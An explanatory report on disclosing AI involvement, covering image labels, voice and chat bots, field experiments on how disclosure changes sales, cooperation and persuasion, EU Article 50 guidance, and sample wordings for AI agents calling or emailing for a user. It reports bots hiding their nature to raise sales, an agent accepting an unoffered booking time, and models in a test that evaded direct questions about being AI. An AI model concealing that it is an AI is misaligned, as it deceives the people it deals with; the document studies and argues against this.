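At current labelling rates, a missing label is weak evidence that a post wasn't made with AI, and anyone who treats it as proof will often be wrong. As platforms label more AI posts, a missing label becomes better evidence, but the fakes that escape labelling also become more convincing. If platforms labelled 90% of AI posts, people would have good reason to trust an unlabelled post, and a propagandist could exploit that trust by removing the origin data from a fake.

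Pawelczyk and colleagues tested whether labelling some AI images makes people more confident that unlabelled images are genuine. Participants saw twelve posts, six of them with AI images. In two of the three groups, three of the six AI images had a label. This left AI images in three of the nine unlabelled posts, so the chance that an unlabelled image was AI fell from 50% to 33%. Someone who knew these proportions and ignored the pictures should have become 17 points more confident that an unlabelled image was genuine. Ratings of the unlabelled images rose by only 1.9 points on a 100-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 3.1).

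The comparison is rough, because participants did not know the proportions, could judge the pictures themselves, and rated whether the event had happened. Still, they drew a much weaker conclusion than the formula would justify. The rise was larger for genuine photographs (2.4 points) than for unlabelled AI images (1.1 points, which could be due to chance). The study was too small to confirm this difference, but if it is real, the missing labels mostly made people's beliefs more accurate.

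*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, which had 11,044 participants, found that labelling only some AI media made unlabelled content seem more authentic. *It Works When It Works*, however, found almost no net effect on unlabelled AI images. Seeing labels on some images made people trust the rest more but also made them more suspicious in general, and the two reactions apparently cancelled out.

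Höltervennhoff and colleagues showed 24 posts to 1,354 people in the EU and the US. In one group, every AI image had a label, yet 67% of that group said they had noticed AI images without one. The question may have encouraged them to say yes, but the answer also suggests that many people don't trust a missing label. Platforms currently miss a lot of AI content, and people who assume this will learn little from the lack of a label.

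Some people assume that a post without an AI label is true, but a picture made by a human can still accompany a false claim. This assumption may be why labels on AI images made people in this experiment more receptive to false claims with human-made pictures. One post used a real photograph to claim that an unknown species had appeared in Chernobyl. Labelling every AI image correctly would not have exposed that claim, because only the caption was false.

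Explaining the system to users may not prevent these mistakes. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* cites research on warnings about disputed content, where unflagged items gained credibility even after researchers had explained the labelling policy. Labelling genuine content looks more promising. Pawelczyk and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which adding "Verified" labels to news headlines removed the extra trust in unlabelled ones. YouTube displays "Captured with a camera" in a video's description when Content Credentials confirm it. Labels would probably have to be that explicit, since adding the photographer's and agency's names to the real photograph in Adena and colleagues' experiment reduced the share of people who thought it was AI-generated only from 47.2% to 42.9%.

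### Who made the post and who answers

A label on a post tells people how it was made, but they may also need to know who will reply if they comment. Suppose a nurse runs a GP surgery's Facebook page. If she illustrates a post about flu jabs with an AI image and answers every question herself, a label on the image would alert patients to the AI where it hardly matters. If she writes the posts herself but leaves the replies to an AI, the posts wouldn't need an AI label, and a patient could describe her symptoms to software while believing she was writing to the nurse.

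European law treats these situations separately. Whoever uses AI to make a deepfake must disclose it, while the duty in Article 50(1) falls on the provider of a system that talks to people. A typed reply has no image file to carry Content Credentials, so the platform has to either rely on the account's owner to declare the AI or look for signs of automation itself. Instagram's account label is meant for AI creators, and a follower could reasonably read it as describing the pictures and expect a person to answer messages.

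Nobody seems to have audited how often accounts that use AI to answer people disclose it. Rijsbosch and colleagues summarise the nearest evidence, a 2025 study of TikTok accounts that produce AI posts automatically. Creators had labelled 30% of the posts and mentioned AI in the captions of another 12%, while TikTok had labelled 1%. These figures cover the accounts' posts, not their replies to people. A label on the account can compete with other marks, such as the blue check mark on Big sis Billie's profile.

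Chen and colleagues ran one of the few experiments on account labels. Besides the news images, the pupils saw six posts in which an AI account replied to another user. One group saw the words "AI social bots" right after the account's name. Another group saw the same label and could hover over it to read an explanation that a large language model wrote the replies.

Pupils who saw the simple label looked more at the details of the bot's account than those in the other groups. They also trusted the bot more than the control group did and were more willing to interact with it, but the label lowered trust when it appeared on news images. In interviews, pupils said that a label on a reply made the situation clearer, whereas on news it seemed like a warning. Some disliked knowing that the account was a bot, and one complained that there was "no real person responding, only robots".

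Only 54 pupils gave usable answers to the questionnaire, and they read replies to other people instead of having a conversation themselves. The published measures cover attention, trust and willingness to interact, but not whether pupils thought a person or a machine had written the replies. Some pupils mistook unlabelled AI content for human work, so the account label could probably have reduced such mistakes, but the experiment does not show by how much it did.

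## What people do differently once they know

A surgery can easily count how many callers hang up on Emma, but it needs a survey to find out what they believe. Companies therefore tend to judge a notice by what people do after it. If disclosure drives customers away, companies have a reason to hide the AI or mention it late.

### The sales calls of 2019

The 79.7% fall in sales mentioned earlier comes from *Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019). A financial services company phoned more than 6,200 customers with a highly structured sales pitch, delivered at random by either a human worker or a voice bot. Some bots never disclosed what they were, while others did so at the start, after the conversation or after the customer had bought something, according to *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times* (INFORMS, 2019), a summary by the journal's publisher.

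Bots that never disclosed they were bots sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. Bots that disclosed it at the start made about 80% fewer sales from the same number of calls. Customers who knew they were talking to a bot were curt, and their calls were much shorter. They also thought the bot was less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although it was just as competent. Sales fell less among customers with more experience of AI.

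The effect was also smaller when the bot disclosed later. That is expected for a disclosure after the purchase, which comes too late to affect the customer's decision or to help them. Article 50 now rules out both late versions in Europe.

### Newer field experiments

Xu, Dai and Yan (2026), in *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, found a much smaller loss. They worked with YunYou Freight, a Chinese platform that matches truck drivers with loads, and had its voice bot call 11,000 drivers. In one group, the bot first introduced itself as the company's "AI customer service". It then called itself "the dispatcher", as it did in the calls without disclosure.

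Disclosure lowered the share of drivers who responded by 11 percentage points. But the share who seemed willing to take the load hardly changed, rising by an estimated 0.8 points with a margin of error of about three points. Perhaps most of the drivers who didn't respond because of the disclosure didn't want the load anyway. A driver's decision depends on the route and the pay, and the bot told drivers that someone else would discuss the price with them later.

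Xu and colleagues also tested a bot that said things like "um" and "well". With this more human speech, disclosure lowered the response rate by about 5.5 points instead of 11. The share of willing drivers was also 15 points higher with the disclosed, hesitating bot than with the plain, undisclosed one. The hesitations may have worked partly by making some drivers doubt or forget the disclosure, but the main results don't include what drivers thought they were talking to. A company that uses a more human voice to make up the loss from disclosure may therefore also be weakening the disclosure.

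The platform had already adopted the new speech by December 2022, so these calls took place before most people had used a chatbot like ChatGPT. There seem to be no published field results for disclosure by current voice models. *Justification for AI Use* (2025), a trial registered by the University of Cologne, is meant to test whether a different opening sentence keeps customers more engaged in fully automated calls.

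*Do Consumers Respond Positively to ChatGPT Aided Ads* reports that consumers responded better to advertisements when they learned that ChatGPT had helped write them, both in a field experiment on social media and in a survey. One reason disclosure didn't put them off may be that reading an advertisement doesn't require cooperating with the AI.

### Cooperation with announced bots

Economists use the prisoner's dilemma to study cooperation. In one version, two players get 30 points each if both cooperate and 17 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 37 and the other player gets nothing. Each player therefore scores higher by defecting, whatever the other does, but both score higher if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

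Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019), in *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, had 698 people play at least 50 rounds with a human or a learning program. They told about half of the players the truth about their partner and told the rest the opposite. Players who thought their partner was a bot cooperated about ten percentage points less, whether or not they were right. When players thought the program was human, it was better than real people at keeping cooperation going, but disclosure removed this advantage.

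The gap was not significant in the first round, but it appeared in the second and lasted for the rest of the 50 rounds, even though the program kept rewarding cooperation. Another 190 players were told that people do better if they treat the bot as a human, but this made no difference. The program may have widened the gap, because it learned to expect less from players who knew what it was and then became less likely to seek mutual cooperation.

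*Algorithm exploitation* (2021), which reports nine experiments, found that people cooperated less with AI partners than with humans, even though they expected both to cooperate about equally. They also felt less guilty about exploiting an AI. *Exploiting the machine* (Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in repeated games, even when the AI was playing on behalf of a person who would bear the loss, but found no such difference in single-round games.

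The reaction also varies by country. Deroy and colleagues (2025) found that Americans cooperated less with artificial agents than with humans, while people in Japan treated both alike. Participants in both countries knew what they were playing with, so the difference must come from how they felt about it.

Conversation may remove the penalty. In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), 234 people played repeated games, most of them against OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Without chat, players cooperated with the AI in 49% of rounds. A single chat before each game raised this to 84%. When players could chat before every round, they cooperated about eight percentage points more with the AI than with another person, though the gap was no longer significant in the last three games.

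No human pairs played without chat, so the experiment can't show whether chat removed a tendency to cooperate less with the AI or whether there was none to begin with. The AI also punished players who defected, and for longer than humans did, so players lost out by exploiting it. In an earlier experiment with 1,152 people, reported in *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (2024), AI agents with a "fair" persona achieved as much cooperation as humans did with each other, but agents with a selfish or purely cooperative persona did not.

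### Closeness

In Kleinert and colleagues' experiments on closeness, German university students exchanged answers to set questions with a partner of the same gender. The partner's replies were prewritten, but random delays made them seem live. Afterwards, students chose one of nine pictures of two overlapping circles to show how close they felt to their partner.

On personal questions, the AI scored 4.48 out of 9 and the humans 3.85 when both were labelled human. The AI's answers contained more about feelings, relationships and the self, and students felt closer to partners who revealed more. People may hold back with a stranger who could judge them, whereas the AI was inventing a student's life, so disclosure carried no risk.

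An AI label lowered average closeness from 4.17 to 3.72. Judging by the published averages, the AI's answers and the human answers both scored about 3.7 under that label, so the AI's answers no longer scored higher. The label appears to have lowered scores more for the AI's answers than for the human ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. Students told that they had an AI partner also wrote about 8% less, but they felt about one point closer to that partner at the end than at the start.

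### Arguments about policy and conspiracy theories

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, gave 1,601 Americans a message written by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. One group read that an expert AI model wrote the message, another read that a human policy expert wrote it, and a third read nothing about the author.

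Unlike with Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot, many people did not realize that an AI had written these messages. Without a label, 31% of readers thought an AI had written the message, 39% thought a human had, and the rest were unsure. With the AI label, 94.6% thought it was an AI. Yet the messages persuaded all three groups about equally, raising support by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Support after the AI label differed from support without a label by only 0.11 points (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96). The groups also rated the message's accuracy similarly and were about equally willing to share it.

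Gallegos and colleagues chose policies that few people had strong views on, and used messages that relied on facts and expert support. They suggest that such arguments are credible whoever makes them, and that a label might weaken a message built on personal stories more. Calling the AI an "expert" may also have offset some distrust. Older readers were a partial exception, as messages labeled as AI-written persuaded them about three points less than messages labeled as human-written.

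Boissin and colleagues (2025) found that when a chatbot argued against people's conspiracy beliefs, it mattered little whether they thought they were talking to an AI or a human. However, the review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes a study by Ballot and colleagues in which 554 people discussed COVID-19 conspiracy theories with a language model. The conversations weakened their belief in the theories, more so among those who thought they were talking to a human.

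Other research suggests that such differences are small on average. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* cites a meta-analysis of 121 experiments with 53,977 people. AI and human communicators had similar effects on attitudes and behaviour, and AI was less effective only at changing what people intended to do. The meta-analysis compared communicators rather than notices, so it did not directly test the effect of disclosure.

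### Why identity matters in some cases and not others

These results make more sense given that a reader can judge an argument without knowing who wrote it, while closeness depends on the other party. People may also see little point in making an effort for a machine that doesn't care whether they do.

| Outcome | What it mainly depends on | Effect of an AI label or disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Support for a policy (Gallegos and colleagues) | Arguments | No detectable change |
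| Willingness to take a load (Xu and colleagues) | Route and pay | No detectable change |
| Buying on a sales call (Luo and colleagues) | Patience with the caller and trust in it | About 80% fewer purchases |
| Cooperation without chat (Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues) | What players expect from a partner and feel they owe it | About 10 points lower |
| Closeness to a partner (Kleinert and colleagues) | The relationship | 0.45 points lower on a nine-point scale |

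This explanation came after the results, so it needs to fit other studies too. If it is right, a label should matter more when the source is part of the evidence. A photograph is evidence of a flood because a camera was there, which is not true of an AI image. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, labels lowered belief in what AI images showed by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations in two experiments. Headlines offer almost no supporting evidence, so readers have to rely on the source. As expected, *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (2024) found that the label lowered trust even in headlines that were true or written by humans.

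The explanation also predicts that good arguments should offset a label's effect. The review of medical misinformation describes studies by Ji and Zhang in which an "AI-written" label made corrections of health misinformation less persuasive, but strong arguments partly made up for it. That partial effect is a problem for a strict version of the explanation, and Ballot and colleagues' result is a bigger one. Their participants had a conversation, in which politeness and effort may matter as well as facts, but so did Boissin and colleagues' participants, so the difference between the two studies remains unexplained.

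The evidence conflicts partly because some researchers asked people what they thought of a message instead of measuring whether it changed their minds. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they had an AI label. In another, people thought an adviser was less competent once they knew it was an AI, but were just as willing to use its advice.

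In the sales calls, the bot offered the same product whether or not it disclosed that it was a bot, but customers who hung up early heard less about the product. Gallegos and colleagues' participants were in a paid survey, so they had reason to read the whole message. On a real website, an AI label could reduce a message's influence because fewer people read to the end, even if the label made no difference to those who did.

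### What behaviour can't tell us about belief

The effect of a notice on behaviour can be written as:

**Change in outcome = Δ × k + d**

Here Δ is again the rise in the share of people with a correct identity belief, k is how much the outcome changes for a person whose belief the notice corrects, and d is any effect the notice has without correcting a belief, for example by annoying people who already knew. A company that counts sales measures only the left side of the equation and can't work out Δ from it.

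In Gallegos and colleagues' experiment, Δ was about 64 percentage points (94.6 − 31), while support changed by only 0.11 points. Most people had read and believed the label, although the change in support alone would not show this, and k was close to zero. If d was zero, dividing the confidence interval for the change in support by 0.64 puts k between about −2.7 and 3.1 points. The label could therefore have weakened the message by up to about a quarter among the readers whose belief it changed.

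People's behavior can also change in ways that an overall rate doesn't show. Players in Anwar and Georgalos's experiment cooperated at least as much with the AI as with a person, but they seem to have used different strategies. When they could chat before every round, the most common strategy against the AI was to cooperate whatever happened (40% of players, compared with 15% against a person). Against a person, the most common was tit-for-tat, or copying the partner's last move. These strategies are hard to tell apart, though, because partners rarely defected.

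A large change in behaviour is also a poor measure of belief. In an experiment where people wrote to "Chatbot D12" and "Sam", most of the 22 participants suspected that both were chatbots, yet they still wrote more to Sam, according to PsyPost. Sam's name and introduction apparently affected how much they wrote without convincing them that Sam was human. With so few participants, this is only suggestive.

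Dislike of AI can also make a notice look more informative than it is. If the same notice corrected the beliefs of as many people in Japan as in the United States, cooperation might still fall only in the United States. A company that compared cooperation in the two countries would wrongly conclude that the Japanese had missed the notice.

### The incentive to hide the AI

Companies have noticed the sales figures, and so have the people who advise them. Temple University's business school, where Luo works, announced the 2019 results under the title *Chatbots can help improve sales…provided you don’t reveal it’s a chatbot*. A company that ignored the law and its customers' interests would hide its bot as long as the extra sales were worth more than the expected cost of exposure:

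**extra sales > chance of exposure × loss if exposed**

On Luo and colleagues' figures, a company that discloses its bot loses about 80 of every 100 sales it would make by hiding it. If the company puts the chance of exposure at 5%, exposure would have to lose it more than 1,600 sales for every 100 the hidden bot makes (80 / 0.05) before disclosure became the better choice. A service like YunYou Freight, where disclosure didn't reduce the number of willing drivers, would gain little by hiding the bot, and even a small risk of exposure could outweigh that gain.

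In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025), 2,905 people played five games for money in which ChatGPT could make one player's decisions. People trusted a partner 74% of the time when a human decided and 62% when ChatGPT did. Players who could hand their decisions to ChatGPT did so 41% of the time when their partner wouldn't know and 38% when their partner would.

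In an experiment by Dvorak and colleagues, some players knew only that ChatGPT might be making their partner's decisions. They behaved much as they would towards a human, although they expected many people to use ChatGPT. This gives companies a reason to prefer vague notices. "Some replies may come from an AI" sounds transparent, but people may go on acting as if they had been told nothing. The European Commission's objection to general statements that a website uses AI is therefore useful even when those statements are true.

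Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues suggest that people might accept some concealment if it leads to better cooperation. They compare it to orchestras that audition musicians behind a screen so that the jury can't discriminate. A bot can't ask someone for permission to conceal what it is without revealing it, so society would have to agree on a policy in advance. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the jury knows about the screen and uses it to judge better, whereas a customer on a sales call doesn't know the caller is a bot, and the seller gets the benefit.

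### What happens when people find out

Google demonstrated Duplex, a voice assistant that booked restaurant tables by phone and added "um" and "ah" to its speech. According to Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues, critics called it deceitful, or even horrifying, to hide that the caller was a machine, and demanded that such systems identify themselves at the start of a call.

McGuire, De Cremer and colleagues (2023), in *The reputational and ethical consequences of deceptive chatbot use*, ran four experiments on how hiding a chatbot affects a company's reputation. In the first, prospective customers rated a company that hid its chatbot as less ethical (3.83) than one that disclosed it (5.10), with a company whose practice they didn't know in between (4.39). Trust followed a similar order, but the difference between the company that hid its chatbot and the unknown one was not significant. Customers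 may be more ready to reward a company for disclosing a chatbot than to punish it for hiding one.

Staff reacted more strongly. In the second experiment, participants played employees at a made-up company. Of those whose manager expected them to hide the chatbot, 53% said they would leave if they could, compared with 10% of those told to be open about it. Companies often rely on employees to hide a chatbot by stepping in when it fails and keeping up the pretence, so hiding it may make the employees who know want to leave.

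A company that hides its chatbot may hurt its employees' job prospects elsewhere. McGuire and colleagues asked 50 professional recruiters to assess a candidate. When the candidate's previous employer had been open about its chatbot, 22 of 25 recruiters would have hired the person, compared with 6 of 25 when the employer had hidden it. Recruiters also offered about 17% less pay when the employer had hidden the chatbot.

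Participants in these experiments were told outright that a company had deceived its customers, which real customers seldom learn. The experiments also measured opinions and hypothetical choices, and none tracked a company's sales after it was caught. The formula above requires both the chance of exposure and the size of the loss, and there seem to be no good field estimates of either. The gain from hiding a bot shows up in sales figures within days, so a company that waits for equally clear evidence of the loss will probably keep hiding the bot.

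## How an AI agent should disclose itself to the people it deals with

In most of the studies above, a company ran the AI and a customer talked to it. An AI agent, meaning an AI system that acts for someone, can reverse those roles. Suppose Joan asks Meta's agent Muse to book a table at a restaurant. Muse phones the restaurant and a waiter picks up. Joan is the principal, the person the agent acts for. The waiter is the counterparty, who has to deal with the agent although he never chose to use it.

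Consumer products can now make such calls. *Meta brings Pixel-like Call for Me features to Muse for $20/month* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that Muse can phone American businesses for paying subscribers. Google's Gemini can do the same from some Pixel phones, and Grok Bot can call individuals who have consented.

Joan signed up for Muse and can see from the app that it is an AI. The waiter who answers Muse's call has no app, so Meta can't show him a banner, and he depends on what Muse says during the call. He is probably busy, and if he misunderstands, he may turn away other customers on a full night to hold a table that Joan never agreed to take. A restaurant also has to answer its phone, so he can't avoid the call the way people can often close a chatbot they dislike.

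### Google Duplex

Google's AI voice calling system, Duplex, did not introduce itself in its first public demonstration in 2018. After an outcry, Google promised that the product would have "disclosure built-in" (Statt, *Google now says controversial AI voice calling system will identify itself*). Android Authority's *Google Duplex is still creepy, but it’s ready for the real world* describes a second demonstration, in which Duplex introduced itself and told the business that it would record the call. But when Google released Duplex to a few phone owners that November, reporters recorded a real call to a restaurant, and The Verge's *Google is being vague with disclosure in early real-world Duplex calls* (2018) criticised the wording of the disclosure as too vague.

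An AI agent's disclosure has to change whenever the speaker does. A year after Google first demonstrated Duplex, restaurant workers told The Verge that its calls sounded unmistakably human, and some were in fact made by people. Google said that human callers started a quarter of Duplex calls, and that a person stepped in during another 15% that the AI had started. A fixed opening such as "This is an automated call" would have been false when a person started the call, and would have stopped being true when a person took over from the AI.

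The Verge's *How to opt out of automated Google Assistant calls to your business* explains that Google automatically signed up restaurants and other businesses for these calls if they had a Google business page.

Google's current caller does better. It identifies itself as an automated system calling on a customer's behalf and says that Google monitors and records the call, according to Retail Insider's *When the first customer to call your business is an AI Assistant* (2026). A business can also opt out during the call by saying something like "Please stop calling my business", according to Google's help page. This helps because the business may not know that a settings page exists.

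In September 2026, Koebler reported in *Meta Tests Muse AI Agent Calls That Are Actually Made By Humans* that Meta was also testing a version of Muse that could hand requests to people in a call centre. One employee wrote that a tester who learned only afterwards that a person had made the call was worried about information they had shared believing only an AI would handle it. Here the principal was wrong about who was making the call. The business would have been right to think it was talking to a human, but might have mistaken the caller for the customer's friend or secretary.

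### What agents disclose now

For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected public information on 30 prominent agents up to the end of 2025. They found no documented default disclosure behaviour for 21 of them. They also made the stronger claim that most agents by default give users and outsiders no notice that they are dealing with an AI. A University of Cambridge press release, *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, repeated it.

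The data show only that Staufer and colleagues found no public documentation of disclosure for 21 agents. Their "Identify to humans" field covered whether an agent identifies itself as AI to people other than its user, and whether it marks its output, for instance with a watermark. They relied on documents, websites and demonstrations, and wrote "None found" where they could find nothing public. They did not test the agents by having them phone or email anyone, so some of the 21 may disclose that they are AI without their developers having documented it.

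A completed field doesn't prove that an agent discloses anything, either. The entry for Anthropic's Claude Code gives the company's position on watermarks and mentions a policy that forbids using Claude to convince people they are talking to a human. That policy is a rule for users and doesn't show what a stranger would read in an email from the agent. Staufer and colleagues also found that makers of business software generally leave disclosure to the companies that use the software. The researchers invited all the developers to correct their entries, but received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents.

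The Index predates the start of Article 50 by seven months, and some suppliers have changed their products since. On 3 August 2026, the day after the duty began to apply, Zeeg's *AI agents now disclose themselves at call start* (2026) announced that its new phone agents would come with an opening message telling callers they were speaking to an AI. But the business can edit that message, so it can presumably remove the disclosure. Bland, which lets agents such as Muse make phone calls, offers users a sample instruction for the agent to "introduce yourself as my assistant" and ask what time a business closes. A shop worker answering that call would probably picture a human assistant. The European Commission considers the word "assistant" too vague to serve as a disclosure on its own.

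### What the European Commission expects

In its guidelines on Article 50(1), the European Commission wants agents to disclose "both their artificial nature and the person on whose behalf they are acting". Its examples include agents that make bookings, manage correspondence, negotiate contracts and buy things. Since the duty falls on the provider, a private user like Joan would have no disclosure duty of her own in Europe.

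When a provider can't predict whom an agent will meet, as is often the case, the Commission expects the provider to design and instruct the agent to disclose itself wherever it is reasonably likely to interact with a person, including someone who represents a company. The agent must do this by its first interaction with each person, so if a waiter hands the phone to his manager, the agent has to disclose itself again.

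The duty does not cover backend exchanges between AI systems if nobody is meant to see the output, as when two agents compare delivery prices. It would be different if a patient's agent phoned Emma, the AI receptionist, about a rash, because Emma would turn the call into a written request for a member of staff to read. On the Commission's reasoning, the request should probably state that an AI described the symptoms.

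A calling agent should disclose itself on every call, rather than use software to guess whether a person or a machine has answered and disclose itself only to people. *FEND* (2026), a study of such software, warns that an agent that mistakes a human for a machine may talk over them or hang up. The same error would deprive that person of the notice, whereas an unnecessary notice to a machine wastes only a few seconds.

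The legal basis for these rules is not entirely secure. In a commentary on an earlier draft, Conventus Law points out that the AI Act never uses the word "agent", and that the Commission extended the duty from cases where an agent will certainly meet a person to cases where it plausibly might. A court could reject the duty to identify the principal, because it comes from the Commission's interpretation and not from the Act itself. According to the European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), the guidelines apply only once the Commission has formally adopted them in all EU languages, although the duty in the Act is already in force.

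### What a full disclosure contains

A counterparty needs up to six facts, each of which prevents a different mistake.

| Fact | False belief it prevents | Main support for including it |
|---|---|---|
| That it is an AI | A person is calling | Experiments and the AI Act |
| Who the principal is | The agent acts for its maker, or for nobody in particular | Contract law and the Commission's guidelines |
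| What it is there to do | It is neutral, or only making conversation | An experiment on persuasion |
| What it may agree to | Its "yes" always binds the principal, or never does | Contract law and companies' refusals to deal with agents |
| Whether anyone records the exchange | Nobody else will hear or read it | Recording laws and current practice |
| How to reach a human | Nobody can sort out a mistake | A new right for customers in California |

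Two reasons for the first item are that some workers thought Duplex sounded human and that a third of HeartBot's users took it for a person.

Disclosing the principal matters because the third party may need someone to hold responsible. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) explains that when a human agent with the authority to make a contract discloses the principal, the contract is between the principal and the third party, who can judge whether the principal is able to keep it. If the agent hides the principal, the third party can treat the agent as the other party to the contract and sue the agent for payment. That is little help against an AI agent, which owns nothing and cannot be sued. *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that people will want to know they can recover their losses, especially in deals where one side pays or delivers later.

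An agent's purpose can matter even to people who already know it is an AI. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, disclosing the chatbot's intent roughly halved its influence. Google's assistant calls several businesses for a customer and sends the customer a summary, which, according to Retail Insider, notes any vague replies. A roofer who gets one of these calls may think she is answering one customer's casual question. If she knew the purpose of the call, she might look up the price instead of promising to ask the owner. A job applicant who gets a call from an employer's agent also needs to know whether it is arranging an interview or already conducting one.

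People can overestimate or underestimate an agent's authority. The waiter may think that Muse can promise a deposit when Joan has allowed it only to book. *How to Count AIs* cites a ruling that people generally don't have to ask about the extent of an agent's authority unless something seems suspicious. If an agent appears to have authority it lacks, the law puts much of the risk on the principal. Courts developed these rules for human agents, but if courts apply them to AI, Joan could owe a deposit she never approved. Telling the waiter about the limit therefore protects both him and Joan.

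Some companies in South Korea, by contrast, treat agents as if they had no authority. 안 (2026), in *고객님, AI세요?* ("Customer, are you an AI?"), reports that the country's three mobile operators and the internet company Naver have restricted customer service calls from AI agents because, the companies say, they can't verify that the account holder authorised the call. A human representative can show a letter of authority and an identity card, but an agent has no settled equivalent. The companies still answer some general questions from agents, and they phone the account holder directly about anything that requires an identity check.

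These companies would not accept an agent's own claim to be authorised, since a fraudster's agent could make the same claim. This is one reason to include a way to reach the principal, or someone else who can speak for them. California has recognised a similar need among customers, and from 1 January 2027 it will require businesses to try to connect people stuck with a chatbot to a person within 15 minutes or call them back, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). That rule doesn't help the waiter, because he is on the business's side and the right belongs to customers.

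The person an agent deals with may also not realise how many people can hear or read the exchange. Meta told its employees that Muse gives the user a transcript and a summary of each call, and a live supervisor monitors some of Google's automated calls. A waiter might tell an agent that a well-known customer has booked the next table, without knowing that the user will read this an hour later. Some American states also require everyone on a call to consent before anyone records it.

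### When to disclose each fact

The waiter needs only three of the six facts to decide whether to continue: that the caller is an AI, whom it is calling for and what it wants. The agent should open with these, because reciting all six at once would try the patience of anyone with customers waiting. It should wait until he has finished his greeting, since he may not take in anything it says while he is talking. It should also avoid putting the key word in a polite stock phrase, where it is easy to miss, as Sara's greeting did with "chatbot".

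The agent can disclose the rest one fact at a time, as each becomes relevant. It should ask before it records, state the limits of its authority before discussing terms, and give Joan's number before it hangs up. This order is based on a judgement about how people listen, and the experiments on AI notices haven't tested it.

The agent should repeat that it is an AI and whom it is acting for just before the other party commits to anything. The waiter may have forgotten, or his manager may have taken over. The Commission also thinks reminders will probably be necessary where people need to stay aware of and in control of an agent's actions. One repetition in a short call is unlikely to tire anyone.

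The agent should then ask the other party to confirm the terms. For a restaurant booking, it should read back the day, time and number of people, and wait for a clear yes, not just an "mm-hmm". In AI Rudder's press release *CALL-E Lets AI Agents in ChatGPT, Muse and OpenClaw Make Real Phone* (2026), the company's chief executive describes a restaurant host who says "Tuesday at… let me check" and an agent that cuts in with "Great, Tuesday it is", accepting a time she never offered. AI Rudder sells software that is supposed to prevent this, so the story is part of a sales pitch, but the mistake is plausible. Even a clear yes confirms only the booking, because the waiter could agree to every detail and still think he was talking to Joan's secretary.

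AI Rudder also requires the user to approve the exact plan before each call. Without this approval, an agent might confidently claim authority that the person it represents never gave it.

An agent also has to answer truthfully whenever someone asks what it is. Gausen and colleagues distinguish between identity and role. Under their proposal, an AI may answer yes to "Are you a maths tutor?" because an AI can have that role, but it must disclose that it is an AI when asked "Are you a human?". An agent could therefore answer "Are you Joan's assistant?" with a plain yes, and the waiter would take this to confirm that it was human. Answering "Yes, I'm an AI system acting for her" would also tell him that he is dealing with an AI.

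Staff at the Korean companies sometimes discover that a caller is an AI only when they start an identity check. An agent that hasn't already said it is an AI should do so at that point, even if it is asked only "Are you the account holder?" Its developer has to test whether it does, since many of the models in *RealityTest* evaded even direct questions about whether they were AI.

### Sample disclosures

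For a **phone call**, Joan's agent could spread the six facts over the conversation like this:

| Moment in the call | Words |
|---|---|
| After the waiter's greeting | "Hello, this is an AI system calling for Joan Pritchard. She'd like to book a table for Friday." |
| Before any recording | "I'd like to record this call so she can check the details. Is that all right?" |
| Before the booking | "I'm the AI calling for Joan. I can book the table, but she'd have to approve a deposit herself. Is that four people at seven on Friday?" |
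| Before hanging up | "I'll give you Joan's own number in case anything changes." |

These sentences contain 71 words and take about 28 seconds to say at an ordinary pace of 150 words a minute. The opening takes seven seconds. Any caller would need some of that time to ask for the table and confirm the details. If the waiter objects to the recording, the agent should continue without recording or keeping a transcript.

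In an **email**, the notice can be longer because the reader can go back to it. *AI Agents Under EU Law* points out that someone who gets an email from an agent may not know that an AI is involved. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) therefore extends the duty of transparency beyond the agent's user to everyone its actions affect. One of the Commission's examples is an email with an AI label at the top. Joan's agent could write to a plumber under the subject line "Boiler repair quote, sent by an AI for Joan Pritchard" and begin:

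> An AI system wrote and sent this email for Joan Pritchard, who has not read it. She would like a quote for repairing the boiler at her house. The system can arrange a visit but cannot accept a price. It stores your replies, and Joan can read them. You can speak to her by calling the number below.

Without the words "who has not read it", the plumber might see the AI label and still assume that Joan had checked the email, since many people now use AI to draft messages that they then check. If Joan had reviewed the email and sent it herself, she would be the one communicating with the plumber, and the Commission would not require the notice under Article 50(1).

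In a **marketplace negotiation**, the agent has to be open about its aim without giving away its principal's position. It could start a chat with someone selling a bicycle like this:

> I'm an AI agent negotiating for Joan P., who wants to buy your bicycle. My instructions are to get a low price. I can agree to a price within a limit she set. Joan can read this chat. If you'd rather deal with her directly, I can ask her to reply.

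The seller learns that the agent can make a binding deal, but not that Joan would pay up to $200. Human buyers don't reveal their limits either, and a seller who knows there is a limit isn't misled by not knowing the figure. Before the deal, the agent could write: "I'm an AI buying for Joan P. Do you agree to sell her the bicycle for $140, with collection on Saturday?"

### How agents identify themselves to software

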